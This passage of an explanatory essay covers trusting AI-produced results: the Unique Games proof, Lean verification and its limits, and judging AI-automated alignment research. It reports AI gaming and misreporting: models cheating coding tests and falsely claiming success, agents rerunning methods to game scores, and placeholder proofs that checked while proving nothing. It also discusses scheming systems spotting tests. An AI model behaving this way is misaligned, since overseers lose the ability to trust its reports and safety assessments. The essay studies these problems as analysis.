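A colouring that obeys all the rules is easy to find if one exists. The player picks a colour for one box and follows the rules from box to box, and if two rules clash she starts again with another colour. But if every colouring breaks a few rules, this method fails, because following a rule that should be broken makes the later colours wrong too. The theorem is that, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from puzzles in which no colouring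 obeys even 1%. The same holds for percentages closer to 100 and 0. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The theorem settles how well computers can approximate many other problems. One is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number, and the theorem implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard. A programmer can therefore stop looking for a better guarantee without understanding the proof. This is black-box acceptance, but it is better justified than Carl Braun's acceptance of the chlorine wash, because a proof covers every case and his figures showed only that the wash had worked so far.

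Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, looked at the manuscript on the day of its release. In text messages that Aaronson published, she described its central construction as a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Such a code represents a colour as a much longer string of symbols. The test compares symbols from a few places in the string, chosen with some random noise, to check whether the string is a proper encoding. Moshkovitz called the new code "some alien craziness" and wrote that it was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that researchers already had for this purpose.

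In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) calls the device a latent alphabet gadget and found no precedent for it. The gadget uses a large hidden set of symbols. Noise rarely changes the output of a decoder that works as intended, but it affects every sufficiently rich family of linear functions. This lets the proof apply an existing theorem unchanged, so part of the argument is familiar. Moshkovitz still found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked an AI model what the gadget was supposed to achieve, and the model combined claims from all over the paper to answer.

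### How a computer checks a proof

The manuscript comes with a version for Lean, the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is spelled out down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Until recently, writing one took enormous effort. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. AI systems now do most of this writing.

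A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each proof. Lecture notes from MIT call everything else, including any code an AI system writes, "untrusted search". The kernel should accept a proof only if every step follows, however the system arrived at it.

Lean's kernel can have bugs, and in August 2026 its developers described one that could have let a false proof through. Programmers have written independent checkers, which the Lean Kernel Arena tests on invalid proofs. Running several checkers on the same proof helps as long as they do not share a bug.

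About 45% of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. The three that OpenAI withdrew on 7 October did not. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error broke the argument in one of them, as well as a construction that the other two used. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step, as it would the gap in Cauchy's proof. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, and they consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics.

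### Why a proof can use concepts its readers lack

A reader can trust a theorem whose proof uses an unfamiliar idea because, in logic, a definition is an abbreviation. Suppose an AI system proves that 10⁵⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 3 using a word it made up, "zib", for a number of the form 3k + 1, where k is a whole number.

| With the new word | With the definition put in its place |
|---|---|
| 10 is a zib. | 10 = 3 × 3 + 1 |
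| The product of two zibs is a zib. | (3a + 1)(3b + 1) = 3(3ab + a + b) + 1 |
| So 10⁵⁰, a product of fifty tens, is a zib. | So 10⁵⁰ = 3k + 1 for some whole number k. |
| So 10⁵⁰ − 1 is a multiple of 3. | So 10⁵⁰ − 1 = 3k, a multiple of 3. |

Somebody who has never heard of zibs can read the right-hand column and reach the same conclusion. Logicians describe this with two properties:

- Eliminability: for every statement that uses the new term, there is an equivalent statement that does not.
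- Conservative extension: adding the definition does not let anyone prove a statement in the old terms that they could not have proved without it.

The second property follows from the first. If you take any proof of a statement that uses only old terms and replace the new term with old ones wherever it occurs, the result is still a proof. Its last line is unchanged because the new term was never in it.

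The statement of the Unique Games theorem uses only rules, colours, percentages and NP-hardness, all of which computer scientists understood before October. The strange code appears only in the proof. A reviewer who understands the statement and trusts the kernel can therefore accept the theorem without understanding the concept behind the code.

Replacing every defined term in a proof with its definition is possible in principle but seldom in practice. If a proof has a chain of 30 definitions, each using the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes more than a billion copies of the original terms. People need concepts to follow such a proof even though the concepts are not logically necessary.

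The guarantee also holds only for genuine definitions. "Let q be the largest whole number" is not one, because it assumes that such a number exists. Since q + 1 is larger than q, that assumption leads to a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean accepts a new object only if the user constructs it or adds an explicit assumption, and it can list the assumptions behind any theorem. Users can also create new kinds of object by fixed rules, and these are more than abbreviations. The reassurance about them comes from a 1997 result, described by Hales, that translates a system much like Lean's into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets.

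In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalize the proof in Lean, whose libraries lacked some of the number theory involved. In one, an automated system filled the gap with placeholders that "type-checked while proving nothing". In the other, a team finished only by taking two deep theorems as explicit assumptions. By late June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had guided ChatGPT to a complete version that assumed only the axioms of mathematics.

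### When the new concept is in the statement

Suppose the system mistakenly defines a zib as 3k + 1 where k may be a fraction. Every whole number is then a zib. For example, 2 is 3 × ⅓ + 1. The kernel rejects the proof about 10⁵⁰ − 1 at its last step, because 3k need not be a multiple of 3 when k is a fraction. But suppose the theorem is that every whole number above 1 is a product of zibs. This is false under the original definition, because multiplying zibs always gives a zib, and 2 is not one. The mistaken definition makes the theorem trivially true, since every whole number is itself a zib, so the kernel accepts the proof.

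If a new concept appears in a theorem's statement, somebody has to judge whether its definition means what the author claims. Familiar concepts can go wrong too. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version in Lean, which would eventually expose the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

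How much people have to read to check what has been proved varies enormously. In one manuscript, OpenAI's model proves that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out. Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a trick. But Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the definitions of the exceptional groups were correct.

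According to Xena, the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that its code proves the statement. This is reasonable, because the theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. The argument is weaker against a definition so loose that it let extra groups onto the list.

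Even an old concept may have no trusted definition in Lean. When a researcher used AI to formalize a result about how hard it is to prove that multiplication is associative, Lean had no established library for that field. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) therefore warns that the new definitions are a possible source of error, even though the author inspected them.

A supervisor can also check whether the Lean theorem is the one in the paper. Of about 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, Xena found around 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. In one of these, the paper settles a question in algebra open since 1960, but the code covers only one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Johan Commelin, who directs the group that maintains Lean's mathematical library, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that matching the code to the paper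 "needs human experts to read the Lean code". In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an AI agent found and formalized the results, and people checked that the Lean statements matched the intended claims.

### What checking leaves out

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it does not show whether the theorem is interesting or which steps contain the new ideas. *Optimal bounds for the length and number of unit fraction representations* (2026) describes an AI paper on ways to write fractions as sums of terms like 1/2 and 1/7. The AI paper proves one theorem by an elaborate method over several sections and a later one by a much simpler method. Mathematicians who read it found that the simpler method also proves the first theorem, which the AI paper does not mention.

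Xie tried to pick out the new ideas in 38 of the 372 sets of results by having an AI read each set separately. Many proofs applied an established method in a new setting, and Xie found no new theory on the scale of the few that have reshaped whole fields. If this is typical, the unfamiliar concepts in these proofs are mostly local devices like the latent alphabet gadget. The evidence is limited because the AI usually looked for at most three devices in each set, and an AI asked for separate devices could miss a broader idea connecting them.

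If a device helps with a different problem, that is one sign it is worth learning. Xie took a lemma from OpenAI's paper on logic circuits with three layers of gates and used it to prove a limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers. To find that use, somebody had to separate the lemma from its original proof.

### Mathematicians' responses, and the case for understanding

OpenAI's release divided mathematicians. Quanta Magazine reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, a group of over 800 mathematicians, called for a boycott of the company and described the release as a show of power rather than scholarship. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, saw major advances in it. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his field too vague to check, so he could not point to a specific flaw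 in them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the manuscripts as something like "raw data" for now.

Some people want to change how mathematicians work with AI. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into a form that computers can check, but they worry about calls to do it as quickly as possible, because a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. The mathematician Thomas Bloom is changing a website that tracks Erdős's open problems to draw more attention to why results are true and to stop people treating the problems as a scoreboard.

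Park makes a broader case for protecting human understanding, which Park calls a capacity, whereas a proof is a product. People acquire understanding through years of training, and a country that stops paying for the training cannot quickly get it back. After the Erdős conjecture was settled, nine mathematicians checked the argument and rewrote it in a form that others could build on. In another of Park's examples, researchers worked out how a small neural network did modular arithmetic (the kind used on a clock face) because they recognised in its calculations a mathematical technique they already knew.

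These examples show that people need training to use a result, but not that they must understand it before anyone relies on it. Park also wants AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that a machine can check. Park acknowledges that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question, problems that only people who understand the subject are likely to notice.

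### Whether understanding can come later

Some mathematicians expect people to understand these proofs eventually. A blogger quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon predicts that people will read the proofs, fix them if necessary and write clearer versions, but that all of this "will take time". Writing the clearer versions may be quick. According to the same post, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked the AI model Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

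The Komlós conjecture is the best evidence so far. The conjecture is that, for any collection of vectors of length at most 1, each vector can be given a plus or minus sign so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed constant, however many vectors there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) traces what happened after the first proof, which gave a constant of about 7.5. A further AI-assisted proof lowered it to about 6.9. Afonso Bandeira wrote up a simplified version once it was clear that many of the advanced tools served only to improve the constant. Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof, and Nikhil Bansal explained a third, based on an algorithm.

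This may not work for other results. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 20 months. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand the proof. The length of the code is weak evidence that no one will. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and specialists had already understood a human proof of that theorem for about thirty years.

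In *The Legibility Problem*, the biologist Matthew Carter worries that AI systems could produce discoveries faster than people can interpret them, and in concepts that do not match human ones. Useful results might then go unused among thousands of others. Carter proposes building AI tools specifically to explain findings. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results.

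People may also come to understand a theorem without ever learning the concept used in its first proof. The elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture replaced the earlier machinery instead of explaining it. Moshkovitz suspects that the Unique Games theorem also has another proof, using the half-space code, which she considers natural. If somebody finds that proof, computer scientists could understand why the theorem is true and still not know why the alien code works.

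## AI-written safety research judged by people

People have to judge any argument that an AI system is safe to release, even as AI agents take over more of the research behind it. No program can check such an argument the way Lean can check a mathematical proof that nobody understands. Most of this research is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Waiting to see whether reviewers accepted a bad argument is unsafe, because the event that would prove them wrong is a dangerous failure after release.

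Reviewers of safety research often have to rely on judgment alone, like the philosophers who argued about "voluntary", but with far more at stake.

Human judges also get little chance to learn from a false rejection. If they reject a sound argument, the developer doesn't release the system, and nobody finds out that it would have been safe.

Smaller failures do give some feedback. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledge that misbehaviour in current systems is often easy to catch, because the systems write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. But they worry that methods tested on these systems may stop working on more capable ones.

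### From experiments to a verdict on safety

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers find out whether the next is safe. At each step, people and agents combine the research into an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves, the estimate could still be badly wrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

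1. Reaching the estimate takes judgments that have no clear standard of success and that people get systematically wrong.
2. Agents trained on people's verdicts will make errors too, mostly of the kinds that reviewers miss.
3. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or use arguments that people cannot follow.
4. Even if every result is correct, people may overestimate what the results show together.
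5. Other fields correct such errors by trial and error, but here one error could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

Safety research requires judgment because researchers cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. They study substitutes instead, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and someone has to decide how far the results apply to the real system. Even an agent that only runs tests has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them.

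### The aether as a precedent

Bowkis and colleagues' example of experts getting such judgments wrong is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. They write that physicists accepted it "despite the lack of supporting evidence" until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it.

Physicists had good reason to believe in the aether, although nobody had detected it directly. Interference experiments had given strong evidence that light is a wave, and every other wave they knew of needed a medium, as sound needs air. They had no concept of a wave without a medium. Michelson and Morley found almost no sign of the earth's motion through the aether, but Hendrik Lorentz kept the aether by supposing that moving objects contract slightly. Einstein's theory of special relativity then made the aether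 unnecessary.

Careful people with good evidence agreed that the aether existed, and they were wrong. The aether is therefore a better example of a missing concept than of careless judgment, which makes it a more worrying precedent. But it doesn't support the broader claim that human judgment in science has been "consistently unreliable", because a list of famous mistakes cannot show how often experts are wrong. Such a list also leaves out reviewers who were right, like those who rejected animal magnetism and N-rays.

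Physicists also corrected their mistake, because they could repeat the measurements as often as they liked without endangering anyone. Bowkis and colleagues draw this contrast themselves, and their argument depends on it more than on any general claim about how often experts err.

### Errors that get past reviewers

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 contain an obvious error and another 100 a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones. This halves the number of faulty papers but raises the share of errors that are subtle from 50% to 90%. If developers then train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, and a paper with a subtle error wins approval more often than an honest report of an inconclusive experiment, the agent will produce more subtle errors.

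The size of this effect depends on how often flawed work looks better than sound work, which Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate. They do cite figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that AI systems can present failed work as finished, but they include only cases that people caught. To measure what reviewers miss, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team get an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them. This test would cover only errors that somebody could think of planting.

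Some AI mistakes may be easy to understand but hard to anticipate. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the system under test could then detect from the name that it was being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it. The reviewer would not need a new concept to understand the problem once somebody pointed it out.

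An argument that depends on an unfamiliar concept is harder to judge. The proof of the Unique Games theorem used one, but the theorem was stated in familiar terms and a computer had checked every step. A safety assessment has neither advantage. Even its central term, "scheming", is unsettled, since some researchers apply it only to systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Many of its steps are also judgments about how much an experiment shows, which no proof assistant can check. Bowkis and colleagues give no example of a safety argument that people cannot follow, but they suggest that one may arise as agents become more capable.

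### Ten papers that share an assumption

Reviewers can also reach a wrong conclusion even when every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Suppose the system is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and each of ten papers reports a result three times as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the combined odds favour safety by 3¹⁰ to 1, or 59,049 to 1. The probability of scheming falls from 50% to about 0.002%.

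Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, a scheming system would produce the same ten results as a safe one. If the assumption is true, a scheming system would almost never produce them. Overall, the results are about a tenth as likely from a scheming system as from a safe one, so the probability of scheming is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Another hundred papers with the same assumption would not lower it further.

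This is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't require a mistake in any single paper. Human research has the same problem, but agents that share the same training are likely to add more connections between results. New abilities can too. If a system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

Specialists have proposed mapping such connections in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that shows which claims depend on which. This would help with the ten papers only if somebody had already noticed the assumption they share, because people can't add an assumption to the diagram until they have thought of it.

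Because human verdicts are unreliable here, Bowkis and colleagues want a better way to train agents. Developers could train agents on a task people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the agents also become good at designing new tests. People could tell whether this had worked only if they could judge the new tests. The other option is scalable oversight, including debate, though a debate judge may also lack the necessary concept.

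### Starting with what people can check

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is more hopeful, partly because some safety research is much easier to check than the rest. The essay divides research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only need to check whether a number has improved. For what Carlsmith calls normal science, they can use experiments or, in mathematics, proofs. For conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think it through, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

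Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science and that developers should automate this part first. The automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on ways to evaluate the rest, such as studying how an AI system's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. Carlsmith thinks this approach has a real chance of working but lists many ways it could fail. Carlsmith also doubts that AI help would let ordinary online workers judge new research in string theory.

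The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is largely about how much an experiment settles. The road reviewer also had a measured result, but she drew the wrong conclusion from it because she lacked a concept.

A commenter on the essay gave a similar example from biology. Some sources give about 1 millisecond as the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, while others give 10. According to the commenter, the shorter figure measures how long the chemical takes to leave the gap between cells, mostly by drifting away. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. To find the error, somebody has to ask whether the experiment behind the shorter figure measures reabsorption.

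Carlsmith replied that normal science involves plenty of conceptual thinking, and that the division is about how people can check an idea, not how they come up with it. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance, but physicists could test it. Likewise, if an AI system proposed that the two experiments measured different things, biologists could probably test that.

People can usually check whether an AI system is right when it points out a conceptual mistake in a paper, but not when it reports that nothing is missing. Training the system to find such mistakes does not remove this difficulty, because nobody can count the ones it fails to mention.

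Carlsmith answered that other fields face much the same problem, provided the AI system is not deliberately withholding what it knows. A company that asks an AI system for a more efficient design can test its suggestions, but cannot be sure the system hasn't missed a better one. This is a fair reply to the claim that safety research is uniquely hard to automate. But, as the essay acknowledges, evaluation problems in other fields may have lower stakes. The company loses only an improvement, while an overlooked flaw in a safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

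### Ten failures that already had tests

AI agents are already doing well at safety research that people can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems to reduce in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

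Each problem had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers measured what fraction a method closed of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They then took the geometric mean of these fractions, which rewarded methods that worked on all the tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third would score 40%, because the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 is 0.4. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test hidden from them entirely.

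The leading method for each of the ten problems improved the model's score on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these problems contributed 30 ideas covering seven of them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

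The comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. The fixes may also have weakened other abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on general ability would reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Monitoring after the runs found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

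These results support Carlsmith's plan to begin with measurable work. The hidden test used existing concepts, so the researchers did not have to trust an agent's explanation of its method. The agents' work also showed little sign of ideas foreign to the field. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing flattery were variations on one published approach.

But people had named and described all ten problems beforehand. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against if a failure is unknown or has no test. They also found that gains did not carry over when agents worked with only one test, so it mattered that people had chosen several different ones.

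People also chose the measure in an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, which reports that agents closed 97% of a performance gap at a cost of about $18,000. Bowkis and colleagues expect that agents will eventually design such measures themselves. A flaw in a measure would then affect all the later research that used it.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models decide whether a safety experiment is worth doing before anyone runs it. Since there were no results to compare with, it used the preferences of human researchers as the right answers.

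Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often the preferences from one pair's discussion matched those of the other pair on the same question.

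| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion | 49% |
| After discussion, when the researcher felt strongly confident | 68% |
| The same, with scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion raised agreement above chance only when combined with strong confidence, and the 83% in the last row comes from fewer than 20 pairs of proposals. To get a larger set, Baig and colleagues added comparisons between proposals for different questions. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time.

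The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given a margin of error of about ten points. The other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Models did worse when both proposals answered the same question, partly because they gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats of the test, going from 48% to 60% in the main one.

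Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the human researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. Another reader correctly calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, since they had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them. The labels are therefore quick opinions, less considered than a funding committee's verdicts.

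### An AI judge that knows better than the experts

More time and discussion would probably improve the experts' labels, but would not reveal that they all lack the same concept. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of proposals, and in ten of them the better choice depends on a concept that no expert has. The experts agree on the wrong answer to all ten and are right about the other 90. An AI judge that copies the experts would score 100%, while one that has the missing concept and always chooses correctly would score 90%. Training AI judges for a higher score would therefore teach them to make the experts' mistakes.

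Discussion also cannot supply a concept that both researchers lack. Baig and colleagues transcribed the researchers' conversations and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases the two had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work. In 17% one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A partner can correct a misreading or point out earlier work, but a concept missing from both researchers' thinking won't cause a disagreement, and neither will bring it up.

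Keeping only confident judgments may also remove the most useful cases. A researcher is likely to feel unsure about an unfamiliar idea, and the benchmark leaves out unsure judgments. If the researcher confidently dismisses the idea, the pair can stay in the benchmark, with the dismissal as the right answer.

A model's low score could reflect poor judgment or superior insight, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The models that Baig and colleagues tested changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, which suggests poor judgment.

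The same difficulty affects *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers published the following year. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. The study takes this as a sign that the ideas were weak, not that people had overlooked good ones. Most of them probably were weak, but the experts were predicting which projects would succeed, and they might also have given a low rating to a good idea that depended on a concept they lacked. Testing this would require carrying out some of the projects.

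Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects whose results are already known to people but are too recent to be in the agents' training data. The known results could then show that an agent was right and the experts wrong. This would work for past experiments on existing systems, but not for claims about how a more capable system will behave after its release, because there are no results yet.

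## How a reviewer can notice that a concept is missing

A reviewer may notice signs that a concept is missing, even though she cannot search for an idea that nobody has had. In several of the historical cases, something looked wrong years before anybody could say what it was. But the same signs often have ordinary causes.

### Five warning signs

| Sign | Where it appeared | Wait for the concept | Ordinary causes |
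|---|---|---|---|
| Similar groups have different results | The Vienna clinics, from 1841 | Over 20 years | Chance, or a hidden difference between the groups |
| Two accepted principles conflict | Carnot and Joule on heat, 1848 | 2 years | A faulty measurement |
| People list exceptions to a rule but do not explain them | Abel's series, 1826 | 21 years | A missing fact, or a rule that is only approximate |
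| Verdicts follow how odd something seems, not whether it is true | "Voluntary" and "looks red", from 1949 | 12 years | Odd claims often being wrong |
| A predictor beats experts but offers no explanation | AlphaZero's chess moves, from 2017 | Still waiting | Known factors, combined more consistently |

When similar groups differ, a reviewer can at least calculate how often chance alone would produce such a difference. If she compares 20 pairs of identical groups using the usual 5% threshold, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Chance could not explain six years of higher death rates in Vienna's first clinic. But most lasting differences have an ordinary cause, such as one hospital admitting sicker patients. The difference in Vienna was an unusually good sign of a missing concept because the clinic a woman entered depended on the day she arrived.

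A conflict between principles often comes from a bad measurement. In 2011 physicists at the OPERA experiment timed particles that seemed to travel faster than light, which contradicted relativity. They later found that a loose cable had distorted the timing. Thomson's conflict over heat was more serious because measurements supported both principles. Conflicts like his are probably the least likely to be false alarms, but they are uncommon.

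A reviewer who treated every exception to a rule as a sign of a missing concept would constantly raise false alarms in medicine or law, where nearly every rule has exceptions. Even in physics, exceptions can be hard to interpret. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune. In 1859 he reported that Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's theory, and he again proposed an unseen planet. That planet did not exist, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's new theory of gravity in 1915. The two irregularities looked alike, although astronomers lacked a fact in the first case and a concept in the second.

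*SLMJury* (2026) reports that AI judges, too, occasionally rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems when the solutions used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. A supervisor can test for this by rewriting sound work in unfamiliar terms and checking whether reviewers accept it less often. Lower acceptance would show that reviewers respond to style, but they might still have every concept they need. Distrusting odd work is reasonable on average. If 90 of 100 odd submissions are unsound, a reviewer who rejects them all is right 90% of the time, but she also rejects any good new ideas among them.

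A predictor that beats experts is weak evidence of a missing concept. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical formulas often match or beat clinicians, and a 2000 review of 136 studies found the formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. These formulas mostly combined factors that clinicians already knew. Before looking for a new concept, a supervisor should check whether a simple formula using known factors does as well as the unexplained predictor.

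Nobody has measured how often these signs are false alarms in general, but even a fairly good sign would often mislead if missing concepts are rare. Suppose one judgment in 100 depends on a missing concept, and a sign appears in 80% of those judgments and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 judgments, the sign appears in 8 of the 10 that depend on a missing concept and 99 of the other 990, so about 93% of alarms are false. Waiting for two unrelated signs with the same rates would reduce this to 61%, but the reviewer would miss more of the real gaps.

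A concept may still be missing even if the reviewer sees none of the five signs. The road reviewer saw none of them because she never compared the junctions that got road signs with bad junctions that did not.

### How common such gaps are

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. This works only if the right theory is probably among those they have considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that it often was not. Scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors came to believe, even though those theories fitted the evidence of the day about as well as the accepted ones. Stanford concluded that today's scientists are probably missing such alternatives too, at least for fundamental theories about things nobody can observe directly.

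Stanford's main examples come from the study of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and form the same part in the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered the possibility that parent and child are alike because both grow from the same inherited material. The evidence also fitted this idea, and Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed a version of it in the 1870s.

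Ludwig Fahrbach replied that most scientific work is recent because science has grown so fast. Many failed theories date from a time when few people had tested them, so their failure is weak evidence against theories that have survived modern testing. Michael Devitt added that scientists' methods have improved. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants have made science more conservative. If so, more scientists help less than it seems, just as ten road reviewers with the same training were little more useful than one.

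Anjan Chakravartty gave a different reply: parts of an old theory often survive in the new one. For example, Carnot's limit on the efficiency of engines survived when physicists abandoned the caloric theory of heat. Stanford objects that people can usually tell which parts of a theory were sound only after it has been replaced, which is too late for a supervisor who has to act on the theory now.

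Stanford's argument gives a reason to expect some gaps but no estimate of how many. Famous cases cannot provide an estimate. Historians remember them for the missing idea and forget thousands of ordinary judgments for which reviewers had all the concepts they needed, which makes gaps look too common. But gaps that nobody has filled yet cannot become famous cases, which makes gaps look too rare. Moti Mizrahi tried to avoid the first bias by drawing theories at random from reference works, and found that scientists still accept most of them. This method is better, but it counts any theory with an undiscovered fault as a success. Historians could instead sample referees' reports from a century ago and count how many went wrong because the referee lacked a concept developed later.

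### Leaving room for an unknown explanation

A reviewer can allow for gaps by reserving some probability for "none of the known hypotheses". Suppose that in 1846 a Vienna doctor gives a 60% probability to bad air as the cause of the first clinic's extra deaths, 35% to rough examinations and 5% to something nobody has proposed. The hospital then halves the number of students and has the clinics exchange wards, but the difference in deaths remains. If this result had a 1% chance under each known explanation and a 20% chance under an unknown one, the probability of an unknown cause rises to 0.01/(0.0095 + 0.01), or about 51%. A doctor who had given no probability to an unknown cause would still divide 100% between bad air and rough examinations.

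The 20% is the weak point, because nobody can work out what an unspecified hypothesis predicts. If the doctor had chosen 1% instead, the probability of an unknown cause would have stayed at 5%. But she doesn't need that number for the useful part of the calculation, which is checking whether every explanation she knows made the result unlikely.

This doesn't help when a wrong explanation fits well. Suppose the road reviewer is 95% confident that the signs work and leaves 5% for an unknown explanation. A large fall in accidents is 80% likely if the signs work and 20% likely under the unknown explanation. After such a fall, the probability of the unknown explanation drops from 5% to about 1.3%.

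### Counting causes seen only once

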